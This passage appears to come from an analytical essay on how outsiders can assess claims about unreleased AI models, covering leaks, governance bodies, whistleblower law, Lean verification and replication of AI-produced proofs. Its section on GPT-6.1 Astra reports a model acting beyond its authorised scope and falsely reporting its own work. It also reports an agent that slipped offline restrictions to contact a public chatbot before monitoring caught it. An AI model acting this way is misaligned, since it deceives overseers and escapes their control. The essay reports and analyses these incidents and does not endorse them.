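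Delays are just as hard to interpret. OpenAI slowed GPT-6 Astra's release in August 2026 because of its cyber capabilities, so that delay was evidence of a stronger model. A month later, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra mainly because of how the model behaved. If OpenAI had given no reasons, outsiders might have drawn the same conclusion from both delays.

A new safety committee also doesn't prove that a company's directors are worried about a new model. OpenAI's board set up a Safety and Security Committee on 28 May 2024, and the same announcement disclosed that the company had begun training its next frontier model. But OpenAI had good reason to create the committee that month whatever the model could do. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who together led the company's research on controlling very capable AI, had resigned two weeks earlier, and Leike had publicly complained that safety had taken a back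 seat to products.

The committee at first included Altman, so he was helping to oversee his own management. He left it in September 2024, when OpenAI made it an independent body of directors chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. The company's leaders brief it on safety tests before major releases, and it can delay a release until they have dealt with its concerns.

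Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 as a group of five trustees with no financial stake in the company. They hold a special class of shares that lets them elect a growing number of directors, up to a majority of the board. The trustees also receive notice of certain major corporate decisions, but their main power is electing directors. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the arrangement without the trustees' consent.

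An outsider would learn more about a particular model from a decision by OpenAI's committee than from one by Anthropic's trustees, because the committee reviews particular models. If the committee publicly blocked a release, outsiders would know which system to ask about. If Anthropic's trustees replaced two directors, the public couldn't tell whether the cause was a dangerous model or a quarrel over the company's finances. But the trustees own no shares in the company, so if they explained their decision, there would be more reason to believe them. At both companies, the people with the power to act depend heavily on what management shows them.

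### How staff concerns reach the public

Staff can speak more directly than a board does, and how they speak greatly affects what the public learns about a model's capabilities.

Anonymous leaks often contain the most technical detail, because people will say things anonymously that could get them fired if they were named. Reuters' source described what Q* could solve and at what level, and the leaked Spud memo showed how far that model's training had got. But readers can't find out whether an anonymous source trained the model or heard about it from someone else. A leaked document is usually better evidence than a source's recollection because it depends less on memory.

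In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and wrote on X that AI could "kill us all in a decade", words that WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) quotes without naming him. NDTV reported that he left before his equity had vested, which is a good reason to think he meant it. But his warning is weak evidence that Anthropic had an extraordinary model, because it was a forecast about the next ten years, and many people who have never worked at a laboratory make similar forecasts. It would have been better evidence of capability if he had described something he had watched a model do. Laboratories also employ thousands of people, so a few alarmed departures would be likely even in an uneventful year.

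Open letters tend to reveal even less about any particular model, since everyone who signs has to agree on the text. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that AI companies hold "substantial non-public information about the capabilities and limitations of their systems", but disclosed none of it. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts their complaints that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws cover reports of lawbreaking, while many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. The letter is strong evidence about the terms on which these people worked, but provides almost no evidence about what the models of 2024 could do.

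Chief executives can also issue warnings, and they know more about unreleased models than almost anyone. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower development of AI capabilities, and the heads of several rival companies agreed with him, according to WLRN. President Trump called the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world a hoax, and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. His question is reasonable. They may be sincerely worried about what they have seen, or a slowdown may suit a company that is already ahead. Either way, their argument was about the pace of progress, and it doesn't show that any of them has AGI, because somebody who expects AGI in two years has as much reason to want a slowdown as somebody who already has it.

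The last route is a legally protected disclosure to a regulator. Unlike a newspaper reader, an official can question the employee, demand documents and go back for more. This route is probably the most likely to establish the truth about a model, but the public may hear nothing for months, or at all. California's frontier AI law requires the state's attorney general to publish yearly reports on such disclosures from 2027, using anonymised and combined information. Outsiders will be able to see that staff have raised concerns, but not which model those concerns were about.

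### GPT-6.1 Astra: a named source

Unlike the Q* story, The Wall Street Journal's report of 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra quoted a named official. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and telling users what work it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

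In the tests, the model sometimes continued a task without asking permission and sometimes turned to external tools when that was unsafe, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. It also gave false accounts of what it had and hadn't done. Jain said it performed worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, although The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* noted that the Journal's report did not identify the two evaluations.

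Jain's confirmation makes it very likely that the model existed and that OpenAI had found these problems. A company gains little by inventing a failed product the day before its annual developer conference. Saying that a model misreports its own work would also be a strange way to promote it to business customers, even though calling a model "too dangerous to release" can be good advertising for its power.

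The public learned much less about what the model could do. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reported that the model had become better at completing complex tasks and less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a job is finished. These improvements may be connected to the faults. Training a model to push past obstacles can also teach it to push past limits that its users meant to enforce, and Jain described such a trade-off. None of the accounts gave a score to compare with a released model's, so outsiders could conclude that GPT-6.1 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at long tasks, but not by how much.

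The coverage also looked more varied than it was. Mint's headline announced a pause, while Digital Trends and The Free Press Journal described a cancellation, but all three were working from the same Journal report. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) credited The New York Times instead. A second newspaper makes a reporting error less likely, but it adds little evidence about the model if both newspapers got their information from OpenAI, whose staff had run the tests.

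In the same week, OpenAI disclosed another incident, which it said involved a different model, as Mint reported. On 20 September, an agent in training had got past the restrictions meant to keep it offline and had contacted a public chatbot. The company's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and staff stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. A reader who combined the two reports could have concluded that a deceptive model had escaped and that OpenAI had cancelled it in a panic. In 2023, people similarly combined a Reddit joke, a summit speech and a disputed letter into evidence of AGI.

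### Contracts and the law

Most laboratory staff say nothing in public. Their silence is weak evidence that there is nothing to tell, because they have usually signed confidentiality agreements, which forbid them to reveal company secrets. Some have also been asked to sign non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticism even if it reveals no secret. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement and put nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk, according to Sayidali and colleagues. The company backed down after press coverage, but an employee who needed the money might have signed.

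Employees may also fear that their employer will find another reason to fire them. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said that her departure was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right. Colleagues thinking of speaking up may not be able to tell either, and that uncertainty alone could keep them quiet.

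Even so, a secret as big as AGI would be hard to keep for long. News of Q* and Spud got out while the projects were still under way, despite the agreements. A lack of leaks is therefore decent evidence against an AGI that hundreds of employees have been using for a year, but very poor evidence against one that a dozen people first tested last week.

Legislators have tried to make it safer to speak, with uneven results.

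| | Who gets protection | What they may report | To whom | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the state's frontier AI law | The attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company | In force since January 2026 |
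| European Union | Current and former workers, contractors and others who learn of a breach through their work | Breaches of the AI Act | The company or the authorities, and the public in limited cases | In force for AI Act breaches since August 2026 |
| US Congress (AI Whistleblower Protection Act) | Current and former employees and contractors of AI companies | Security lapses, violations of federal law and failures to respond to dangers | The federal government, including Congress | Not passed |

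California's law matters most for now because OpenAI and Anthropic are both based there. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) criticised legislators for late amendments that narrowed who qualifies. The final law protects people who test models for dangerous abilities, but perhaps not the engineers who train them, even though those engineers may well be the first to notice a sudden jump in capability. Other Californian laws protect employees more broadly, but mainly when they report that the company has broken a law.

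The European rules cover more people and allow a worker to go to the press, for example when the public is in imminent danger. They will be of limited use to a researcher in San Francisco, because a European court can't easily restore her job in California.

US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and it has had support from both parties since. Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) says the bill is needed because restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements discourage staff from going to the government. According to the Office of Senator Chuck Grassley, 22 groups later wrote to the chairman of the committee responsible for the bill to support it. In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. The bill was still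 pending in early November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). It would protect people from retaliation but offer no reward, unlike the programme for those who report securities fraud, so an employee with a lot of unvested equity might still keep quiet.

In the House of Representatives, Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte released a separate draft in June that would establish whistleblower protections, among many other things, according to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*. They then split it into eleven bills and introduced its rules for the most powerful systems separately as the FRONTIER Act. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of these had reached the House floor by mid-September. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues,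 2026) describes a Politico report that Trahan has since been rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte. Unpassed bills lapse when the new Congress convenes in January, so the sponsors will probably have to start again, this time under Democratic majorities in both chambers.

All three sets of rules are about danger or lawbreaking, and building AGI is not in itself illegal. Suppose an engineer in San Francisco sees an unreleased model safely do most of her colleagues' jobs for a month, with her employer's approval. If she told a reporter, none of these rules would clearly protect her, and her employer could argue that she had given away a trade secret.

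## Can a result be checked without access to the model?

People can check a mathematical proof without trusting its author, whereas an engineer who talks to a reporter is asking to be believed. If a stranger claims that 8,051 isn't prime because it equals 83 × 97, anyone can multiply the two numbers. The check is the same whether the stranger found them through cleverness, with a computer or by luck.

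Longer proofs work the same way. A reader can check that each step follows from earlier ones without knowing who or what wrote the proof, so the model can stay secret.

Checking a proof by hand takes a lot of work. In June 2026, 30 mathematicians met at Harvard to grade AI solutions to ten research problems for a project called First Proof. *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (Johnson, 2026) reports that for seven of the ten, at least one of the four AI systems produced a correct solution. Martin Hairer, a Fields Medalist, told Johnson that it is "quite a lot of effort to convince yourself it's right". The proof assistant Lean can take over most of that effort.

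### How a Lean check works

A Lean check has six parts.

1. *Definitions.* Someone writes down exactly what each term means. Lean's library, Mathlib, already defines prime numbers, for example, but a less common subject may need many new definitions.
2. *Statement.* Someone writes the theorem as a formal sentence that uses those definitions.
3. *Proof.* A person or a model writes the proof, often as short commands such as "simplify this". Lean expands the commands into a complete chain of elementary inferences.
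4. *Kernel.* A small program called the kernel checks every inference against fixed rules of logic. Nobody has to trust the commands or the model that wrote them, because the kernel should reject a faulty chain.
5. *Axioms.* Lean lists the assumptions behind the theorem. Ordinary proofs use at most three standard ones. An extra one is a warning sign, since an author could simply assume the theorem. Unfinished proofs also show up in this list.
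6. *Independent rebuild.* Outsiders download the files, run the check on their own computers and repeat it with a second checker that other programmers wrote.

Software can do much of this checking without supervision. For instance, Lean's public leaderboard for AI formalization uses a tool called comparator to verify submitted solutions automatically.

Lean's kernel can have bugs, though. A false proof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, got past Lean by exploiting one, and an independent checker called Nanoda missed the error too. Using two checkers is safer than using one, but it doesn't guarantee that a proof is correct.

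A more ordinary danger is that the proof is valid and the theorem is the wrong one. Suppose somebody formalizes Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and types "or" (∨) where "and" (∧) belongs:

```
theorem goldbach (n : ℕ) (even : Even n) (big : n > 2) :
    ∃ p q : ℕ, (p.Prime ∨ q.Prime) ∧ p + q = n :=
  ⟨2, n - 2, Or.inl Nat.prime_two, by omega⟩
```

In the second line, *n* is now the sum of two numbers, at least one of which is prime. The third line is the whole proof, which uses 2 and *n* − 2. For *n* = 100 this gives 2 + 98, which is enough because 2 is prime, even though 98 isn't. Lean accepts the proof, the list of axioms looks normal, and every rebuild gives the same answer. But the theorem named "goldbach" doesn't prove Goldbach's conjecture, which requires both numbers to be prime.

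Anyone who reads the second line carefully can catch this mistake. A mistake in a definition is harder to catch, because the definition may be thousands of lines away. If someone defined "prime" so that every odd number qualified, the theorem could have the right "and" and still be trivial, because 100 = 1 + 99.

The risk that a formal statement is rigged depends on how many new definitions the theorem needs. One of the manuscripts OpenAI published in October 2026 claims that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, which would be a big step towards the Riemann hypothesis. The paper is 199 pages long, but the formal statement takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's own definition of the function. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) point out in *On mass-produced math* that this leaves little room for rigging the statement. A number theorist can read the nine lines, rebuild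 the proof and be fairly confident that the theorem is true without reading the paper. A theorem about what computers can do is harder to trust this way because someone must first write a formal definition of a computer.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. ETH is about a problem called 3-SAT. In *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, Dias and Lima (2026) describe it with *n* on/off switches and a list of rules, each involving at most three switches. For example, a rule might require that switch 5 be on, switch 8 be off or switch 9 be on. The problem is to find out whether any setting of the switches obeys every rule.

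Trying every setting of *n* switches takes up to 2^*n* attempts, or about 10^30 for 100 switches. The best known methods take roughly 2^(0.39*n*) steps. ETH is the conjecture that such improvements have a limit. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) gives the formal version: there is a constant *ε* above zero such that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in *O*(2^(*εn*)) time. Nobody had proved this, but hundreds of papers assume it to show that other problems are hard.

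OpenAI's manuscript describes an algorithm that counts the settings that obey the rules, and so also determines whether any exist. Its claimed running time is 2^*O*(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*), where the *O* stands for an unknown constant factor in the exponent. The algorithm refutes ETH only if the exponent divided by *n* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so that it eventually drops below any positive *ε*.

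The bound that OpenAI formalized in Lean is slightly weaker, because log log *n* is squared. The table shows each bound's exponent divided by *n*, using natural logarithms and assuming the hidden constants equal 1.

| Number of switches, *n* | Manuscript: log log *n* / √log *n* | Lean version: (log log *n*)² / √log *n* |
|---|---|---|
| about 10^43 | 0.46 | 2.1 |
| about 10^4,343 | 0.092 | 0.85 |
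| about 10^434,294 | 0.014 | 0.19 |
| about 10^43,429,448 | 0.0018 | 0.034 |

In the first row, the Lean version is worse than trying every setting, which would give a value of 1. But both columns fall towards zero, so either bound would refute ETH. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) makes the same point, and notes that OpenAI's description of the Lean proof does not claim to cover the sharper bound. An error in the manuscript's proof of the sharper bound would therefore embarrass OpenAI, but the Lean bound would still refute ETH.

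Neither bound would show that P equals NP. That would require an algorithm that solves such problems in polynomial time, and the claimed algorithm is still far slower.

Dias and Lima explain the main idea of the algorithm with an example small enough to check by hand. It has three switches and two rules: "switch 1 or switch 2 is on" and "switch 2 or switch 3 is on". Five of the eight possible settings satisfy both rules. Because the rules share switch 2, counting the settings for each rule separately and multiplying would give the wrong total.

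The algorithm gets around this by adding a variable, *T*. In the second rule, it replaces switch 2 with (1 − *T*) times switch 2 plus *T* times switch 3. Setting *T* = 0 gives the original puzzle. At *T* = 1 the second rule uses only switch 3, so the puzzle splits into two parts, one with three good settings and the other with one, for a total of 3 × 1 = 3. As *T* changes, the total follows the straight line 5 − 2*T*. From the line's value at *T* = 1, which is 3, and its slope, which is −2, the algorithm can calculate the answer at *T* = 0, which is 5.

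With more switches and rules, the line becomes a complicated curve, and the algorithm needs more information to reconstruct it. The hard part of the roughly sixty-page proof is keeping the amount of computation this takes well below 2^*n*. This method gives the same exponent as the Lean version, and an appendix uses a different method to get the sharper bound.

Two outsiders, Dias and Lima, assessed the practical value of OpenAI's algorithm from the published text, without access to the model. The manuscript doesn't give the hidden constants in its bound, so they traced them through the appendix. They assumed the proofs were correct and did not check them. For puzzles with only a few rules per switch, they found that the proven bound doesn't beat trying every setting until the number of switches and rules has more than a billion binary digits, and no computer could store a puzzle that large.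 If the algorithm works, it refutes a hypothesis about puzzles that grow without limit but gives no practical speedup.

### The review and Anthropic's claim

OpenAI's model found the refutation of the exponential time hypothesis on 16 October, and the Lean version was ready a day later, according to Infobae's *OpenAI asegura que un modelo sin publicar refutó una hipótesis matemática* (2026). An independent group then set out to examine it: Impagliazzo and Paturi, both at the University of California San Diego, and Ryan Williams of MIT. Impagliazzo and Paturi have a strong reason to look for a mistake, since the hypothesis is theirs. In AFP's *L'hypothèse de leur vie renversée par une IA ?*, Williams says he had been one of its most prominent sceptics and felt vindicated, so the three at least don't all share the same bias.

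The reviewers are unpaid, and Williams has said they signed no confidentiality agreement, according to SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999*. The Tribune's *AI models have produced proofs challenging major theories in maths, computing, physics* cites OpenAI's announcement that they are also free to discuss the work and publish their own conclusions. Enter.co reported that they asked OpenAI for all the raw data, and that the company agreed to publish it and pay for a conference.

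In an open letter, the three warned against treating their participation as certification of the result. Readers could easily mistake a press report that Impagliazzo is examining a proof for a report that he believes it. In the letter, the three also asked the wider community who should receive AI results early, how to reward the people who check and explain them, and how to support students.

AGMAI, a panel of mathematicians based at the Institute for Advanced Study, had objected to this kind of arrangement a day before the announcement. It formed after an approach from OpenAI but works independently. The panel advised companies not to pick who sees results first, because this creates unequal access, lends the company someone else's reputation and lets it choose its reviewers. It recommended publishing in scientific repositories that the company doesn't control, along with formal proofs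 and an account of how the company chose the problems. The objection has limited force in ETH's case, because OpenAI also published the manuscript and the Lean files, and anyone else could start checking the same day.

Port reports in *OpenAI tehisaru kummutas eksponentsiaalse aja hüpoteesi* that Anthropic published its own refutation a few hours after OpenAI. Brunner and colleagues give the same running time for both algorithms. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) explains that Anthropic's algorithm reduces the counting to a single algebraic problem about tables of numbers at the nodes of a network. It adds that both laboratories say their algorithms are not meant for practical use.

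A second proof makes it much more likely that ETH is false, since a gap in one proof would not necessarily appear in the other. But the two proofs may be less independent than they look. OpenAI's appendix also combines tables of numbers along a network, so the methods could be closely related, and both laboratories left out the same step.

That step concerned the definition of a computer. Each laboratory had proved its running time for its own machine model, and neither had formalized the translation to a standard model. A badly chosen model can make a slow algorithm look fast. If multiplying two enormous numbers counts as a single step, for example, an algorithm can hide an exponential amount of work in that step. *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (Alkan, 2026) reports that outside researchers formalized the translation for both proofs in Lean between 2 and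 5 November. Volunteers had also replayed both laboratories' Lean proofs with independent checkers.

On 7 November, when Alkan's report came out, Impagliazzo, Paturi and Williams had not given a verdict. They still had to agree that the formal definitions match the textbook version of ETH, and to check OpenAI's sharper bound. Impagliazzo had told *Science* that the result was "not 100% certain" for him.

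Other computer scientists are already building on the result. Brunner and colleagues state flatly that ETH is false and propose replacing it with the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which neither algorithm contradicts. That hypothesis rules out running times of 2^(*n*^(1−*ε*)) for any constant *ε* above zero. They show that many results that relied on ETH still hold in slightly weaker form under the replacement. Their paper doesn't re-check the refutations, but researchers would be unlikely to rebuild part of their field around a result they seriously doubted. Two laboratories' proofs have passed independent machine checks, and outsiders have supplied the missing step, so ETH is very probably false, and the remaining doubt is mostly about the definitions.

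### When people have to do the checking

In May 2026, the case for OpenAI's unit distance result depended on mathematicians reading the proof. Erdős had asked in 1946 how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The conjecture was that this number grows only slightly faster than *n*, roughly as *n*^(1 + *c*/log log *n*). Under the conjecture, the extra term in the exponent shrinks to zero as *n* grows, but OpenAI's model found arrangements for which it does not.

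Nine mathematicians checked the proof, and outside mathematicians wrote a companion paper about it. In *A Discovery by Accident?*, vzocca argues that the proof is no evidence of mathematical understanding but accepts that it is correct. According to *Authorship in the AI Age*, Will Sawin of Princeton soon improved the result and worked out an explicit exponent. The original question remains open, since nobody knows exactly how fast the maximum grows.

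Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that tracks Erdős's problems, co-wrote the companion paper, according to Tech Jack Solutions. Seven months earlier, in October 2025, he had corrected another OpenAI claim, a manager's announcement that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom replied that "open" on his site only meant that he didn't know of a solution, and that GPT-5 had found existing papers he had missed, as The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reported.

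Lean would not have helped, because the solutions could have been valid without being new. Whether a theorem is new depends on what other people have published, so someone has to know or search the literature. First Proof avoided this problem by using questions whose answers mathematicians had found but not published.

Nine mathematicians are rarely available to check one proof. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, a fraction of those it had given the model. The company claimed full solutions for 63% of the 372 problems and special cases for another 27%. About 42% of the main results came with a complete Lean proof. When Leech and colleagues wrote about the release four days later, there had been three withdrawals and 14 repairs, and nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

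The 17 corrections are weak evidence of how many errors there are in total, because they are only the ones readers found in four days, in a collection that mathematicians think could take months or years to understand. Repairs are normal in research mathematics, as Leech and colleagues point out, and a repaired proof still establishes its result. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to turn out correct or fixable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was mainly worried about the proofs without a Lean version, Infobae reported.

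Some of the manuscripts also depend on one another. One claims to settle Hilbert's tenth problem for the rational numbers by showing that no algorithm can decide for every polynomial equation whether it has a solution in fractions. It uses two other new results from the same release, and nobody had confirmed either. If each of the three proofs independently has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all three are right is 0.9³, or about 73%. A Lean proof of the final theorem that included proofs of the other two results would remove this problem.

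Mathematicians disagreed about how readable the manuscripts were. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of them as AI slop, while Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the ones he looked at cited other people's work better than before. Poor writing matters less when there is a Lean proof, but it still makes the argument harder to understand. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen describes reading a proof in his own field that he presumed correct because of the Lean check. The proof explained routine matters at length and buried the main idea, and he needed time to work out why it was true.

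A Lean proof does not always support the paper it comes with. Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge found that the Lean code and the paper for the Navier–Stokes result contain different arguments, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen still thinks the Lean code proves the theorem.

### What the laboratory publishes

Outsiders can check only what they can read. On the day of the ETH announcement, OpenAI also said that a model had proved that certain quantum field theories exist as consistent mathematical objects in four dimensions. They include quantum chromodynamics, the theory of how quarks and gluons interact. Physicists use these theories routinely and their predictions match experiments, but nobody had rigorously proved that they exist mathematically. Proving this for one of them, pure Yang–Mills theory, is part of a Millennium Prize problem.

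OpenAI did not publish the 1,147-page proof but gave it to five physicists. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* lists them as the Nobel laureate David Gross, Michael Douglas, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. The physicists decided to write their own account before releasing the model's text, and said they first "would like to be convinced that it is correct".

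There is a decent argument for delaying publication. A clear account by Gross and Jaffe would be far easier to check than 1,147 pages of machine-written mathematics, and it could save other physicists months of confusion over a proof that turns out to be wrong. In the meantime, nobody else can look for mistakes, and outsiders have only OpenAI's word for the result. If the five endorse the proof before publishing it, outsiders will have good testimony from well-qualified people, but they still won't be able to check the proof themselves until it is published.

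OpenAI released its third result of that day directly, without a review group. It was a proof of Christopher Sogge's 1991 local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how waves even out when averaged over time. The company said it didn't yet know which of the three approaches would prove most useful. Immediate publication is the best of the three for checking correctness, because a review group can work on a public proof just as well as on a secret one.

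A long OpenAI preprint of 24 November is a good example of what outsiders can do with a public text. It is about matrix multiplication, the multiplication of two square tables of numbers. With the method taught in school, doubling the width of the tables makes the work 2³ = 8 times as large. Computer scientists have spent decades lowering the exponent from 3. OpenAI claimed that the limit is exactly 9/4, so that doubling the width would multiply the work by only about 4.8. The claim is both that algorithms can get as close to 9/4 as anyone likes and that none can do better.

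According to Fakti.bg, Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University and Ryan Williams, one of the ETH reviewers, also noticed while reading it that one of the intermediate steps was a result about element distinctness. This is the problem of deciding whether a list contains the same item twice. The preprint claims that any circuit that solves it for a list of *n* items needs at least *n*(log *n*)^*a* logic gates, for some constant *a* above zero. This bound grows faster than any fixed multiple of *n*, and for general circuits and comparable problems, researchers had not proved one that did so. Williams called the problem "almost a black hole for research from the early 1970s".

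OpenAI had not announced this result, and Zamir said it was unclear whether anyone there had noticed its significance. So two outsiders with a PDF may have spotted an achievement that the laboratory had missed, but they have not confirmed that it is correct. The Lean proof covers only part of the work on matrix multiplication and doesn't fully verify the circuit result. A separate preprint of 4 December presents a similar result for element distinctness, but it has not gone through peer review either.

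### Results that need an experiment

A formal proof can be shared as a file that contains all the evidence for the theorem. A program is nearly as easy to check because outsiders can run it on inputs they choose, although no number of successful tests rules out a failure on the next input. Most of the discoveries people hope to get from AGI are harder to check.

Suppose a laboratory announces that an unreleased model has designed an enzyme that breaks down a common plastic. If the laboratory publishes the enzyme's genetic sequence, outsiders can check the claim without the model, but they need to run an experiment because nobody can tell from the sequence alone whether the enzyme works. A biologist would have to order the DNA, grow bacteria that produce the enzyme, purify it, and measure how much plastic it breaks down compared with a sample that contains no enzyme. She would need the laboratory's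 exact protocol, because the wrong temperature or acidity could ruin the experiment. To test a claim that the enzyme is the best ever found, she would also need the previous best enzyme for comparison.

Her answer would also be less certain than a Lean check. Suppose a replication has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of reporting one that doesn't exist. A success is then 0.80/0.05 = 16 times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. After two independent successes, the ratio is 16² = 256. A failure is only 0.95/0.20 = 4.75 times as probable if the claim is false as if it is true, so a single failure should lower confidence in the enzyme but not rule it out. The replications would not be independent if both biologists got their enzyme from the same batch sent by the laboratory, because contamination could mislead them both.

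Even after replicating a medicine's effect in a dish, outsiders would need clinical trials to learn whether it helps patients, and those can take years. A laboratory could announce a cure made by an unreleased model and release several newer models before learning whether the cure works.

Replicating a new training method is about as difficult as replicating a bench experiment, but the work is done on computers. Suppose a laboratory says that its model has found a way to train language models with a tenth of the usual computing power. To replicate this, outsiders would need the code, the settings and either the training data or an equivalent. They would then train pairs of models at several sizes, one with the old method and one with the new, and repeat each run with different random starting values. They would also have to tune the old method as carefully as the new one, because almost any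 new method looks good against a poorly tuned baseline.

It is quite feasible to check a training improvement on small models without access to the model that found it. Entrants in the public training contest built on the improvement that OpenAI's internal model had posted there. But a saving on a small model may shrink or disappear on a model thousands of times larger. If a full-sized run costs hundreds of millions of dollars, only a rival laboratory could afford to repeat it, and the first laboratory would be especially reluctant to give its method to a rival.

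The laboratory might also claim that its model did most of the research behind an even better model. The main product of that research would be another unreleased model, which nobody could examine without access.

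## Can outsiders establish how a result was obtained?

Suppose two students hand in the same correct solution to a hard problem. One solved it alone in an afternoon, while the other had a hint from a teacher, found half the argument in an old book, spent a year on the rest, and doesn't mention fifty other problems she failed to solve. A marker who sees only the solutions has to give them the same grade, but someone who knew how each solution was obtained would expect very different things from the two students on the next problem.

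When a laboratory publishes a proof from an unreleased model, outsiders can use Lean to confirm that the proof is correct. But a Lean file doesn't record who suggested the approach, where the ideas came from, how much computing power the laboratory used or how often the model failed. Without that history, outsiders can easily overestimate the model's ability.

### Borrowed ideas and human direction

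Outsiders can sometimes easily find out that an idea is old. Thomas Bloom could correct OpenAI's October 2025 claim about ten Erdős problems because the papers that GPT-5 had found were public. Finding a forgotten paper is useful, but it takes skill at searching more than skill at mathematics, and anyone who believed the announcement would have overestimated the model's ability to do new research. By January 2026, more Erdős problems had moved from "open" to "solved" with credit to AI systems. Storyboard18 reported that mathematicians judged the models to have made progress on their own in some cases and to have helped by finding earlier research in others.

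A literature search can turn up an earlier version of a solution, but finding none doesn't show that the solution is new, because the model may have picked up the main idea from a thesis that no reviewer has read.

Many results combine old ideas with new work. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that on 10 November 2026, the five physicists reviewing OpenAI's proof about quantum field theories said they were satisfied. They had checked that the Lean version, about a million lines of code, matches the problem. They published the code but not the 1,147-page text, which they did not claim to understand fully. The proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem statement, believes that with ten Balabans, "this would have been done by the 1990s".

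If Witten is right, the model did an enormous amount of difficult work using an approach that a person had already found. That is valuable, and most human professionals also spend their careers using known approaches. But it is weaker evidence that the model could find an approach where none is known. Witten sees no comparable starting point for the second half of the problem and guesses that a solution is "pretty far off".

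A person can also direct the approach while the model is working. Levent Alpöge described doing this in the four-page note he posted on 20 November with his proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*.

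The note is much more informative than the phrase "with help from Claude". Alpöge works for Anthropic, so he has some reason to praise its model, but he was also giving up credit for what may be the most famous proof of the century, which makes his account easier to believe. An outsider who wanted to confirm it would still have to read his conversations with Claude.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result led to the most serious dispute so far about how a model obtained a proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, poses the problem in four versions. Versions A and B state that a fluid's motion always stays smooth. Versions C and D, which allow a smooth outside force on the fluid, state that this smoothness can break down.

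Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had worked on related problems for about a year, in what Buckmaster calls a personal collaboration. They used Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Their approach came from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had looked for an outside force that would drive a fluid to breakdown. Scientific American reported that progress was slow until 15 August 2026, when Buckmaster and Alpöge proved that the Euler equations, which leave out a fluid's internal friction, can break down under such a force.

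When OpenAI heard the rumour about two Millennium Prize problems on 1 September, it set its new model to work on all six that were still open and some other problems. "We didn't expect it to solve any," the researcher Noam Brown said, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026).

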